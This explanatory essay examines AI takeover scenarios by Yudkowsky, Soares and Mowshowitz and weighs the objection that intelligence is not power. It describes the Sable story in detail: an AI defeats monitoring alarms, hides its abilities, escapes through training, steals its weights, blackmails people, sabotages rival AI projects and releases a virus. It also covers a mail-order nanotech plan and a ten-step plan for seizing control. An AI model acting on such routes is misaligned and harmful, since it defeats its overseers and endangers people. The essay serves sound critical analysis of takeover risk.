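# Fast AI takeover scenarios of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, and the objection that intelligence is not yet power

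## What the argument says and where it came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, two writers on artificial intelligence, argue that an AI much smarter than people could quickly take control of the world if it were hostile or indifferent to us. Many of their critics grant that such an AI would be formidable at thinking but doubt that this would be enough. They argue that someone would still have to run the experiments, pay for the materials, build the factories and get past the people who object, and that a brilliant planner wouldn't obviously make any of this faster.

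People who argue about AI takeover often run three questions together: whether anyone will build an AI far smarter than humans, whether it would act against us, and whether it could win if it did, and how quickly. The subject here is the third. You can believe that nobody will build such an AI this century, or that engineers will learn to give it decent aims, and still think that a hostile one would beat us. You can also expect one within a decade and think that we would win.

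Reviewers of Yudkowsky's latest book separate the questions in much the same way but disagree about which answer is shaky. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee calls the claim that a superhuman AI would gain enough power to kill everyone the weakest link in the argument. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* considers this the strongest part of the book, and doubts instead that anyone will succeed in building the kind of general, goal-driven system the book describes. Specialists mostly side with the second review on the question of power. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, though critical of the book, still finds widespread agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence could dominate the world. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many people in the field were persuaded by Yudkowsky.

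Speed matters because people would need time more than anything else. Over twenty years they might notice what was happening, organise, and build other AIs to help them, but in a week they could do very little. A takeover could still happen slowly, though, and Mowshowitz holds that once an AI can stop any rival AI from being built, it hardly matters how long the rest takes.

### The authors and the history

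Yudkowsky originated the scenarios. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he first tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and then came to believe that such a system could be very hard to control and possibly deadly. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the danger. He also helped start the race he warns about by introducing the founders of the AI company DeepMind to their first major backer.

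Mowshowitz is a commentator who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He publishes five or more long posts there a week, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, and has spent many of them restating and defending Yudkowsky's position. He also has his own takeover scenario, which uses no new technology. He is less certain than Yudkowsky about the whole chain of reasoning and would add "probably" to the claim that everyone dies. But he shows almost no doubt that a hostile superintelligence loose on the internet would win.

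Part of the argument is older than either of them. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently advanced machine could design a smarter machine, which could design a smarter one still, and so on until the result far exceeded human intelligence. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated a version of this idea in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" was their word for self-improvement so fast that one system leaves the rest of the world behind. Hanson opened on 12 November 2008 with an imaginary company that would secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it could burst out and "take over the world", and he asked what could persuade an investor to believe in it. Most of the debate concerned this kind of growth, but it also covered the physical side, in Yudkowsky's post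 "Total Nano Domination" and Hanson's posts "Dreams of Autarky" and "Whither Manufacturing?".

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013 with a 40,000-word technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In *New report*, he called it the compact successor to the debate with Hanson. Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra thinking ability an AI gains by using its present ability to improve itself. In one part, he considers whether the technologies for sensing and handling things would hold back a mind that thinks much faster than its instruments can move, an early form of the objection that intelligence is not yet power. But the follow-up work he hoped for was about cognition, and he deliberately set aside technological acceleration in general.

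Yudkowsky stated the claim about power most bluntly in *AGI ruin* (2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect disaster that he posted on 5 June. He wrote that a system with high enough cognitive powers "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure", provided it has a reasonably wide channel through which to affect the world, such as an internet connection. He is claiming both that the AI would come to overpower us and that it would stop needing our power stations, mines and factories. He supports both claims with a single worked illustration, from molecular nanotechnology, which he presents as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He offers very little other argument in that one numbered paragraph, although the critics regard this step as most of the problem.

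In 2023 Mowshowitz ran a series of Twitter polls to find out which step of the argument people rejected. The polls described a hostile superintelligence that could not improve itself or invent anything fundamentally new, and had to rely on a simple plan using money and hired help. He hoped people would agree that humanity would still lose, though he expected many to doubt at least one step of the plan. Nearly half of the respondents to the final question thought the AI would probably fail.

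On 16 September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which sets out the case for a general audience. They explain why superintelligence would be dangerous, tell one story of how it might kill everyone, and propose an international halt to its development. The publisher summarizes their view of a conflict between humans and a superintelligence by saying that the contest "wouldn't even be close". Reviews of the book brought the objection about practical power to a much wider readership, and people still raise it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay on the confusion of intelligence with power in May 2026.

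### What the words mean

Much of the disagreement depends on what "intelligence" means. Here it means skill at cognitive work such as learning, predicting, designing and planning. Capability is what a system can get done with given resources and in given circumstances. Power is enough control over people, money, machines and territory to get one's way even when others resist.

An architect needs intelligence to design a sound bridge. With a loan, a permit and a construction crew, she also has the capability to get it built, which she loses if the bank withdraws, even though she is as clever as before. She has power if she can get the bridge built even after the town votes against it. A more gifted architect would design a better bridge and might also be better at charming the bank, but she might still be unable to override the town. The dispute over AI takeover is largely about whether greater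 intelligence would let an AI override human opposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a different definition. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their book, they divide the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events toward a chosen outcome. Prediction can be scored objectively. If a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever occurred, it does best on average by reporting its honest estimate. For example, if rain has an 80 percent chance, a forecaster who announces probability *q* can expect a score of 0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is 0.8. Steering leaves the choice of outcome open, so two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite ends.

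Steering is also harder to grade, because success depends on resources as well as judgement. A general's victories, for example, depend partly on his army. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate steering with the chess program Stockfish, but chess avoids this problem because both players start with the same pieces. Outside chess, "better at steering" could mean making better choices from a given position or ending up where you want more often. On the second reading, the claim that the better steerer beats us is close to true by definition, and what remains to be shown is whether anyone could build such a system and how it would get its advantages.

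Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, describes making this mistake himself. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and someone pointed out that by this standard Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin would be the most intelligent people alive. Yudkowsky thinks people hear "intelligent" as a compliment about status, and in *AGI Ruin* he says English has no word for "actually useful cognitive power". That complaint is fair, but how useful a thought is depends on what the thinker has available.

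A superintelligence, or ASI, is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Authors disagree about what else the definition should include. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 version includes social skills, which already bring some power. Mowshowitz's includes enormous speed, the ability to copy itself, and a place on the internet from which it can gather resources. The definition in *The Power of Intelligence* allows unlimited cognitive ability and computing power, with the laws of physics as the only constraint. So two people can agree that "a superintelligence would win" while imagining very different machines, and evidence about the limits of one may not apply to the other.

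Takeover means a lasting transfer of control over the future from humans to an AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines it as a case in which an AI is misaligned with humanity, meaning that its aims conflict with ours, and is able to overpower us. A person or government using an obedient AI to seize control is a separate danger. A takeover need not kill anyone. The claim that it would cause human extinction goes further, and is more controversial even among those who expect a superintelligence to dominate. Mowshowitz thinks the difference between takeover and extinction matters less than people suppose, because survivors in bunkers could never regain control of the future.

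### The objection and the short answer

Critics argue that a plan moves only as fast as its slowest part, which is often not the thinking. If a project takes two years of thinking and eight of testing and building, a mind a million times faster than ours still needs about eight years. The AI also starts with almost no resources, while governments and companies have many and do not want to give them up. In a review in Understanding AI, Lee adds that living organisms, wars and elections may be too complex for anyone to predict by thought alone, so even a superintelligence would have to experiment and would sometimes be wrong. Its human opponents could also ask other AIs for advice.

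In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes a related point about economic growth. He observes that everybody already knows what a good city water system looks like, but poor cities go without one because residents will not pay more, workers fear for their jobs, and armed gangs profit from the shortage. This example applies only partly to AI takeover. A reformer who wants clean water needs most of these groups to cooperate, while a hostile AI might need only a few and could bribe or threaten them. His remarks on manufacturing apply better, because materials and machines limit what a hostile designer can do as much as they limit a friendly one.

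Defenders answer with a chess example, given in the book's online supplement under *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*. Someone playing Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. On this view, a list of obstacles describes what the person listing them would find difficult. A stronger player looks for routes that person did not consider, so failing to see one is poor evidence that none exists. The reviewer for The Argument finds a comparison with a child more convincing. A five-year-old cannot devise a plan to lock a parent in a room, because the child does not know what the parent knows about doors, phones and spilled glue.

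This answer is a good reply to anyone who says "I can't see how it would do it, so it couldn't", but it is weaker evidence that a way to win exists. We are confident in Stockfish because it has beaten people in many games that started even, and nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity after starting with no money and no hands. Lee adds that chess has simple rules and hides nothing from either player, which lets a program look many moves ahead. Parents are also bigger than their children and own the house. A comparison without those advantages would be a better guide, but its outcome would be much harder to predict.

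### The steps from intelligence to control

The general argument is easier to test in pieces. To get from being clever to being in control, an AI would have to do some version of the following:

1. Become smarter, or at least become numerous and fast enough, starting from whatever its makers built.
2. Design what it needs, whether a weapon, a machine or a political strategy, and find out whether the design works.
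3. Get people and machines to act for it, which takes money, persuasion, threats or control of computers.
4. Overcome opposition from governments, companies, ordinary people and other AIs.
5. Run without human industry, so that it still has electricity, chips and repairs when people stop supplying them.

Critics point out that the probabilities of success at each step multiply. If each step had an independent 80 percent chance of success, the AI would complete all five about 33 percent of the time. But the chances are surely not independent. An AI that can design a new technology is probably also good at raising money, and money helps with every later step. Defenders add that each step has many possible routes and the AI needs only one. A constraint that blocks every route, such as a test that takes a fixed time however clever the tester, therefore weakens their case far more than the failure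 of any particular plan does.

The steps need not come in this order, and some may be optional. In Mowshowitz's polls, the AI uses no self-improvement or new inventions, and it relies on human labour until it has control, replacing people only near the end. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI quickly acquires its own means of production early on, before anyone knows there is a conflict, so most of the opposition never gets a chance to act. If he is wrong about that step, the AI has to depend for months or years on electricity and hardware that people supply and could, at least in principle, cut off.

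## Yudkowsky's takeover scenarios, step by step

Yudkowsky has written three detailed accounts of a much smarter mind defeating a civilisation that starts with every material advantage. In the oldest, drafted in 2006 and retold in *AGI Ruin* in 2022, an AI builds its own molecular machinery. *That Alien Message*, a short story from 2008, puts human beings in the position of the AI. The story of Sable, from his 2025 book with Soares, unfolds over about three years, mostly through ordinary companies, laboratories and hospitals. The accounts rest on quite different assumptions, so an objection that refutes one may hardly affect another.

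### The molecular scenario

The earliest version comes from a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He starts with an AI that has suddenly become much smarter than a human and may think a million times faster. It has an internet connection, but no factory or body.

The AI first learns to design several new proteins that would fit together and do chosen jobs. It sends its designs to commercial laboratories that make biological molecules to order, some of which already promised delivery within 72 hours. It then needs one person, whom it can pay, blackmail or fool, to receive the parcels and mix the contents. If the designs are right, the mixture forms a crude machine that takes instructions from outside and builds a better machine. Each machine builds a better one until the AI has general-purpose molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky guessed that all this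 might take about a week after the AI could design the proteins.

At a million times human speed, the AI would do roughly 19,000 years of thinking in a week, mostly while waiting for deliveries by mail. Yudkowsky suggests that it might use this time to find a faster method than the one he describes.

The AI's aim in these steps is "rapid infrastructure", a way to change the physical world on a large scale without waiting for people to do the work. Molecular machines would suit this aim because tiny parts move quickly, and because atoms are precise, plentiful components from which a machine could copy itself. Copying would let the machines spread from a beaker to the whole planet. If every machine made one copy of itself each hour, a single machine would become nearly 17 million within a day.

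In the 2006 version, once the AI has its machinery it can rearrange the solar system as it likes, and people die without a war because it has other uses for the matter in their bodies. The 2022 version keeps the mail-order proteins, the unwitting helper and the first small factory, but the AI now kills people deliberately. The factory makes what Yudkowsky calls diamondoid bacteria, microscopic machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves out of elements in the air. They drift around the world, enter people's bodies and hide there, then kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky gives no timetable, and the AI hardly needs one because nobody knows there is anything to respond to.

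Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and says he has heard this less since AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. That is a fair point against those critics, but his own first step requires the AI to invent several proteins that work together as a machine. A program that predicts the shape of one protein doesn't do that.

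### What he means by a lower bound

Yudkowsky offers the story as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, not as a forecast. If a human writer can think of one plan that would defeat humanity, a superintelligence could use that plan or a better one, even if we can't say what the better one would be. He accepts that the AI would probably do something else. In 2006 he listed several possible improvements on his plan and then wrote, "I don't know. I'm not that smart."

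The plan gives a lower bound only if it would work. The studies Yudkowsky relies on concern what finished nanotechnology could do. Whether anyone could build it from a few vials sent by post, with hardly any failures along the way, is a separate and disputed question. If the plan would work but needed ten years of laboratory trials, it would still set a lower bound, but for a much slower takeover that people would have many more chances to notice.

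In 2006 Yudkowsky also gave a more modest reason for assuming that the AI would be overwhelmingly powerful, calling absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption" for people trying to build a safe AI. Designers can adopt this assumption without evidence about what an AI could really do, just as an engineer can design a bridge to carry a lorry heavier than any on the road without predicting that one will turn up. By 2022 he was stating as a fact that a sufficiently intelligent system would overpower us, which does require such evidence.

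*AGI Ruin* also shows how little room the AI would have for mistakes. Yudkowsky points out that developers couldn't practically train an AI by letting it fail to build nanotechnology a million times. Nor could the AI fail a thousand times at something as drastic as destroying the world's AI chips, because people would notice. So an AI following his plan would have to get a new technology nearly right from what it already knew.

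### That Alien Message

Yudkowsky makes his best-known argument that a mind could learn so much from so little in a fictional story, *That Alien Message*. In the story's world, the average person has an IQ of 140, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, some growing brighter and some dimmer. Each change carries one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The changes stop after 4,194,304 bits, which takes about a month and a half.

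Scientists discover that the bits form a picture, a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, and spend the next ten years working out what sort of space could produce it. Then a second picture arrives, and ten years later a third. By the fifth, they know enough about the physics of another universe to predict almost exactly what they will see.

They eventually conclude that their universe is a simulation running on a computer in the other one. The beings outside are slow and not especially bright. The pictures are frames of a video in which these beings are trying to teach the humans to say "rock", and the humans pretend to be stupid.

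Once the aliens explain how to reply, the humans carry out the molecular scenario. They learn the aliens' psychology and talk their way onto the alien internet in about half an hour of alien time. They break into computers, read the aliens' physics papers, work out the equivalent of protein folding, and order molecules from laboratories. They pay an unsuspecting alien with stolen money to mix some vials. The mixture forms simple machines that build better ones, and the humans can then act at their own speed. By then, three alien days have passed since the aliens began speaking to them, or half a billion years for the humans.

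Yudkowsky tells the story to make a point about how much can be learned from evidence. However clever you are, one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty perfectly informative bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from about a million (2^20 is 1,048,576). By the same arithmetic, a whole picture could at most pick out one hypothesis from a number with more than a million digits. Yudkowsky thinks people who hear that there is a limit wrongly assume it is close to what human scientists already achieve. He suggests that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

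Yudkowsky claims only that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps ranked below Newton's, which is far from knowing that it is right. The scientists in the story also can't tell at first which theory is right. After studying the first picture for years, they have two leading theories, one of them wrong. The second picture decides between the two within 128 bits, and the third forces a major correction to the winner. The scientists need far fewer observations than we would, but they still need new ones, and they wait ten years for each.

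They also learn a lot from experiments the aliens have already done and published. An AI could use our scientific literature in the same way, but it would be worse off where nobody has done the right experiment. Yudkowsky himself says that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. A video of an apple may contain a lot of information about gravity but almost none about how a new protein behaves in a beaker.

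The humans in the story also live about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, fitting half a billion years into three days, or nearly two thousand years into every alien second. The 2006 scenario assumes a factor of only a million. The humans are also numerous, with a hundred million more people born into the team that runs the Earth before the plan begins. I find it easy to believe that a whole civilisation with that much time could outwit the aliens, but the story gives much less support to the idea that one mind could do it by being cleverer.

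### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 scenario moves much more slowly and involves ordinary institutions. In "Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?", part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they explain that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from among the plausible ones. They think a much faster version is plausible too, in which the company tells its AI to improve itself as much as it can.

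**The first night.** After training Sable, a company called Galvanic tests it on a set of hard math problems, using 200,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI systems) for sixteen hours. Sable has long-term memory, reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, and thinks better when it runs on more machines. According to passages from the book in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable produces over a trillion units of thought that night. If each were worth one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all.

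Within an hour Sable's way of thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's alarms no longer detect a plan to escape. Sable has no internet access, so it escapes through its own training. The engineers will adjust it the next day to strengthen whatever thinking solved the problems, so it repeats certain thoughts while solving them, and the engineers unknowingly build its plan into every later copy. Sable could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back to avoid attention. Days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers.

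**The first five months or so.** The copies on customers' networks begin to coordinate. They steal the file that contains the model and use some mixture of theft, fraud and blackmail to get 2,000 GPUs, where they set up a hidden copy. This is a hundredth of the hardware Sable had on the first night. Sable then breaks into Galvanic and replaces a smaller public model, Sable-mini, with its own design, which lets it talk to the general public. Over two months it takes remote jobs, runs scams, befriends lonely people, influences lobbyists and has a human intermediary install robots in a remote barn. It spends another three months mostly sabotaging rival AI projects, though it can't reach some military laboratories whose networks have no outside connection.

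**The pandemic.** Sable can't yet kill everyone without losing its data centres, which need people to maintain them, according to Astral Codex Ten's review of the book. It has a specialised version of itself design a virus, which escapes from an institute in San Francisco. The police arrest a researcher who thought he was making a cure. The virus spreads as a mild cold and later causes cancer, and people turn to Sable-mini to design a treatment for each patient, eventually giving it every GPU in the world. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead. Employers stop resisting automation because they have too few workers, and over the next two years factories build humanoid robots as more people die.

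**After three years**, Sable finally understands its own workings well enough to rewrite itself. It had tried to improve itself soon after escaping but gave up, because further training might have changed its goals and it wasn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand. Now it rewrites itself, uses each improvement to make the next, and quickly becomes a superintelligence. It spends about a week on rapid experiments to develop molecular factories, which may double in number every hour. The remaining people die, either because Sable kills them or because its industry makes the Earth uninhabitable.

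The story includes runaway self-improvement, but only at the end, when Sable is already running the world's medicine and has robots doing much of its physical work. The molecular technology also comes last, and Sable develops it by experiment instead of ordering it by mail, as in the 2006 scenario. A reader who doubts that earlier scenario could still find the first three years of this one believable.

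The Astral Codex Ten reviewer objects to how the Sable scenario begins. He worked on *AI 2027*, in which companies gradually hand the economy over to AI, and he thinks the "parallel scaling" that makes Sable smarter on more machines is an unjustified extra assumption. That assumption turns a world of many competing AIs, each improving gradually, into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. He also finds the hacking and bioweapons unnecessary, since he expects people to give AI control of factories and offices for ordinary commercial reasons.

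AI in Context tried to do without the assumption of parallel scaling in a 40-minute video version. Its Sable is closer to a scaled-up version of current AI systems, in that it thinks in the usual way, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself directly. The plot can therefore work without parallel scaling, but whoever writes a plot also decides whether the AI gets caught.

Other critics, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, doubt that so many dangerous abilities would arrive with so little warning, because AI has so far improved gradually. The LessWrong post *ai can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* replies that this confuses steady growth in intelligence with growth in what an AI can accomplish. A high jumper who improves by a centimetre a month will still go from failing to clear a bar to clearing it in a single month. That seems right, but anyone watching would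 have seen the jumper knock the bar off several times first. Earlier AIs might likewise alert people with clumsy attempts, unless they were clever enough to wait.

### How the three compare

| | Molecular scenario (2006 and 2022) | *That Alien Message* (2008) | Sable (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting resources | A very fast, very intelligent AI with internet access | A civilisation of brilliant people, with vast amounts of time | One night on 200,000 GPUs, then copies on customers' networks |
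| New science needed | Protein design and self-copying molecular machines | The physics and biology of another universe, then molecular machines | A new kind of virus; molecular machines only at the end |
| Human help needed | Laboratories that fill orders and one unwitting helper | The alien equivalents, plus aliens willing to grant internet access | Customers, employers, criminals, researchers and most of the world's health system |
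| Time | About a week in 2006; no figure in 2022 | Three alien days, or half a billion human years | About three years |
| Secrecy | Total, until the machinery is ready or the strike comes | Total | The pandemic is public, but Sable's part in it stays hidden |
| Assumption that carries most weight | The designs work with almost no testing | The clever side has an enormous advantage in speed | Nobody uncovers the plot while people could still shut Sable down |

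In the slower scenarios, the AI needs less advanced science and has to fool more people. An AI that needs only a parcel and a helper has few people to fool, but it must do science far beyond our own. Sable can manage for years with science much closer to ours, but millions of people use its copies every day, and any of them might notice something wrong. If they did, the hidden copy might survive, but Sable would lose the trust that later gets it the world's computers.

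### Predicting the win without the moves

Yudkowsky doesn't think a weak step in one of these stories counts for much against his conclusion. He and Soares present only the ending of the Sable story as a prediction. He gave his reason years earlier in *Belief in Intelligence*, where he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a strange city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that the car will end up at the airport.

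The essay also makes the same point as the Stockfish example using Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, as the stronger player. Someone who could reliably predict Kasparov's moves would play as well as he does, so on this view a critic who demands the AI's exact plan is asking a human to think like a superintelligence.

In the airport example, Yudkowsky says he has to know that his friend wants to get him there, plans well enough to do it, and knows the city. For a hostile superintelligence, we assume the bad intentions and the planning skill. Knowledge of the city is harder to carry over, and the passenger also takes for granted that a road to the airport exists and is short enough for him to catch his flight. If a flood has closed every road, a better driver won't help. Critics who think a takeover would need years of testing, or the cooperation of people who would refuse, are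 saying that there is no usable route. Yudkowsky's argument can't show that they are wrong, because it assumes that there is one.

A commenter on the essay compared the situation to a thermostat. You can predict that a room will stay at 20 degrees without knowing when the heating will come on. The comparison is good, but it also shows that the prediction depends on power, because a thermostat keeps the room warm only if the boiler is powerful enough for the weather.

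Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI would have many possible routes to takeover. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that a superintelligence could get around strict controls on laboratories and a much more secure internet. It might found a religion, or buy robots and build its own laboratory, but they think it would most likely use a route nobody can anticipate today. This is a good reason not to rely on blocking one particular route, but it doesn't establish whether an unknown route exists.

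They have some support from history, because new technologies do take people by surprise. In their supplement, they mention the morning of 6 August 1945, when the world learned that an atomic bomb had fallen on Japan. The public was astonished, but thousands of people had spent years building the factories and testing the parts.

Even if you accept the whole argument, it doesn't establish how fast a takeover would happen. You can be sure that Kasparov will win without knowing whether he will need twenty moves or eighty, and Yudkowsky and Soares readily admit that they don't know the timing. Their reasoning is equally consistent with a takeover that lasts a week and one that lasts thirty years and gives people time to fight back.

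## Mowshowitz's takeover scenario without new technology

Mowshowitz wrote the scenario in his 2023 Twitter polls for readers who stop believing Yudkowsky's scenario when the molecular machines appear. He had noticed that people who ask how an AI would kill us and are told "nanotechnology" tend to decide that nanotechnology is impossible, so they can relax. He therefore removed nanotechnology and anything else a sceptic might call magic, and asked whether the AI would still win.

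### The rules and the plan

Mowshowitz starts by assuming that the AI is fast, can copy itself and is on the internet, which are all part of his definition of a superintelligence. He also assumes that it pursues goals on its own initiative, knows everything written online, and wants everyone dead. He doesn't think the last assumption is necessary, since an AI with other uses for the planet would do just as much harm, but he makes it to avoid an argument about motives.

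Then he takes a lot away. The AI can't redesign itself to become smarter, although it can run more copies and use more computing power. It has no nanotechnology, synthetic biology or new chip designs, and no undiscovered trick for controlling human brains. People can carry on with ordinary research, and the AI can benefit from that or help it along. Its plan also has to be one that a person could have thought of. It goes like this:

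1. Get resources, including a lot of money.
2. Get people to do what it wants, for money or for other reasons.
3. Get things done in the world.
4. Stop any other superintelligence from existing.
5. Accumulate more power.
6. Repeat the first five steps as often as necessary.
7. Carry on when people notice, because they don't shut down the internet and ban computers.
8. Have its own people take control.
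9. Do whatever it likes, including automating the infrastructure.
10. Kill everyone.

Step 7 is an odd item for a plan because it is a prediction about how people would behave. Mowshowitz is confident in that prediction, so his AI doesn't have to hide. He expects it to win even if the public knows that a superintelligence is loose and hiring people, whereas in Yudkowsky's molecular scenario a single leak could ruin the plan.

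Mowshowitz thinks the scenario depends mostly on step 4, in which the AI prevents other superintelligences from being built, and he admits that he rather slipped it in. If other superintelligences exist, they can fight back in something like a fair contest. Once the AI has prevented them, it can take its time, but he doesn't explain how it would prevent them. Unlike making money, which everyone knows several ways to do, stopping every laboratory on Earth from building something has never been done, and the AI has to do it early, with ordinary technology. Even Sable couldn't reach some of its military rivals.

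### What the poll found

Mowshowitz polled Twitter users on each step separately. They could answer that the step would work (a chance above 90 percent), that it probably would (between 50 and 90 percent), or that it probably wouldn't. They could also choose to see the results without giving an opinion. From step 5 onwards, he told them to assume that the AI had already stopped its rivals.

Hardly any respondents doubted that the AI could make money. Mowshowitz thought the doubters were not much more numerous than the few people who give a perverse answer to any poll question. Respondents were slightly more confident that the AI could hire people. They split almost evenly on step 4, with 48.6 percent saying the AI would probably fail and 43.7 percent saying it would succeed or probably succeed. On the plan as a whole, 34.1 percent thought the AI would succeed and 49.1 percent did not.

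The later answers surprised Mowshowitz more. More respondents had doubts at step 5, and the number jumped at step 6, which only requires the AI to repeat what it has already done. Only a modest majority thought the AI would probably take control at step 8, although by then it has no rivals and people have failed to shut it down. About a third thought humans would survive step 10, when the AI runs the world and wants them gone.

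Mowshowitz had heard several reasons for doubting step 6. Some people think the copies would fail to coordinate. He replies that they would be far more alike than the employees of any company, and that even one copy could think fast enough to act as hundreds or thousands of managers. Others think societies push back against anyone who becomes too powerful. He answers that some people do push back, but more go to work for the powerful. He adds that people fairly often gain enough power to try to take over a country, and reasonably often succeed. A coup shows how quickly control can change hands, but its leaders usually begin with part of an army, and neighbouring countries remain outside their control. Mowshowitz suggests that the AI could take over countries one after another, which would give the later ones some warning.

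Mowshowitz has more trouble with the objection that if people could seize power in these ways, somebody would already be doing it. He considers the modern world extremely vulnerable and wonders why so few people exploit it. Part of his answer is that human plotters have limited attention, can't trust one another, risk severe retaliation and mostly don't want to rule the world. But he admits that these reasons seem to be only a partial explanation. One commenter, who agrees that the world is that vulnerable, replied that a model that predicts far more power grabs than we see is missing something important, and that we should trust its conclusions less.

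That seems right, though the gap could favour either side. If the world is safe mainly because plotters get tired and fall out with one another, a tireless AI with loyal copies would be much more dangerous than any human plotter. But countries may be harder to seize than they look, for reasons that neither Mowshowitz nor the commenter has identified, and an AI might face the same difficulty.

The poll can't settle much of this. The respondents were people who happened to see the thread and chose to answer, a group Mowshowitz calls a unique and biased sample that is little guide to the average person. He suspects that some of them were imagining a world already full of superintelligences, which would make their doubts about the first steps sensible. Twitter also reports only totals, not how each person answered across questions, so Mowshowitz's conclusion that mostly the same 30 percent rejected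 each of steps 6 to 10 is plausible but a guess. He hoped to run later polls that would let him check correlations. The votes can show which steps people find hard to believe, but none of the respondents had any experience of a superintelligence, so the poll is not evidence of how hard those steps would be.

The answer options are also too coarse. Someone who gives each of the ten steps a 91 percent chance will tick the same top box every time as someone who gives each step 99.9 percent. If the steps are independent, the first person should give the whole plan a 39 percent chance and the second should give it 99 percent. So a respondent could accept all ten steps with high confidence and still say, without contradiction, that the plan would probably fail.

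### Long odds from many steps

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, made this an objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. Mowshowitz quotes him in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a roundup of reviews. As Marcus describes the book's Sable story, the AI decides to build a biological weapon and blackmails everyone in its way, they all give in, and the authorities somehow never find out. He writes that when you "string together a bunch of improbabilities", you end up with very long odds.

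The same objection applies to the ten-step plan. If the steps are independent and each has a 90 percent chance of success, the AI completes all ten about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). At 80 percent each, it completes them about 11 percent of the time. These percentages and the others below for an AI's chances are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Astral Codex Ten considers a version of this objection reasonable and extends it to include delay. Each stage between today and an AI more powerful than humanity might fail or take a very long time, and enough slow stages could put the danger a century away. In Mowshowitz's plan, delay would matter most during the first four steps, because someone else could build a rival AI while the first was still raising money.

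The chance that every step happens can be found by multiplying the chances of the individual steps, as long as each is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. People often leave out that condition. An AI that has just made a billion dollars and hired ten thousand people has shown that it is extraordinarily capable, so we should expect more of it at the next step than we did at the beginning.

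Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the AI is capable enough to pass each step with 98 percent probability. Otherwise it is much less capable than Mowshowitz assumes, and its chance of passing each step is 50 percent. The overall chance of passing any single step is then 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 79 percent. Someone who treats ten such steps as independent will give the plan a 9 percent chance of success. The correct figure under these assumptions is 0.6 × 0.98^10 + 0.4 × 0.5^10, or about 49 percent.

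The two answers differ so much because each success is evidence that the AI is the able kind. An AI has a 79 percent chance of passing the first step, an 86 percent chance of passing the second if it passed the first, and a 97 percent chance of passing the sixth if it passed the first five.

Nearly all of the 49 percent comes from the 60 percent chance I assumed at the start that the AI was so capable. Someone who put that chance at only 10 percent would get about 8 percent for the whole plan. So correlation is a good answer to anyone who multiplies ten doubts together, but it doesn't settle the main disagreement, which is how capable the AI would be. Mowshowitz came to much the same view after his poll. He decided that arguing over the details was mostly a losing battle, and that the underlying disagreement was about what a superintelligence is and how much intelligence matters.

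Correlation also helps less with steps that depend on things other than the AI's ability. Making money shows that the AI is clever, but it is little evidence of whether a government is a month away from finishing a rival AI. If step 4 had only a 50 percent chance of success even for a very able AI, and the other numbers stayed the same, the chance of completing the plan would drop from 49 percent to about 25 percent.

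Yudkowsky distrusts the method itself. *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates his argument with an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2 percent. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's estimates would still have implied only a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 75 percent. Trump then won enough delegates in the fifth stage that he didn't need the sixth, a fight at the party convention.

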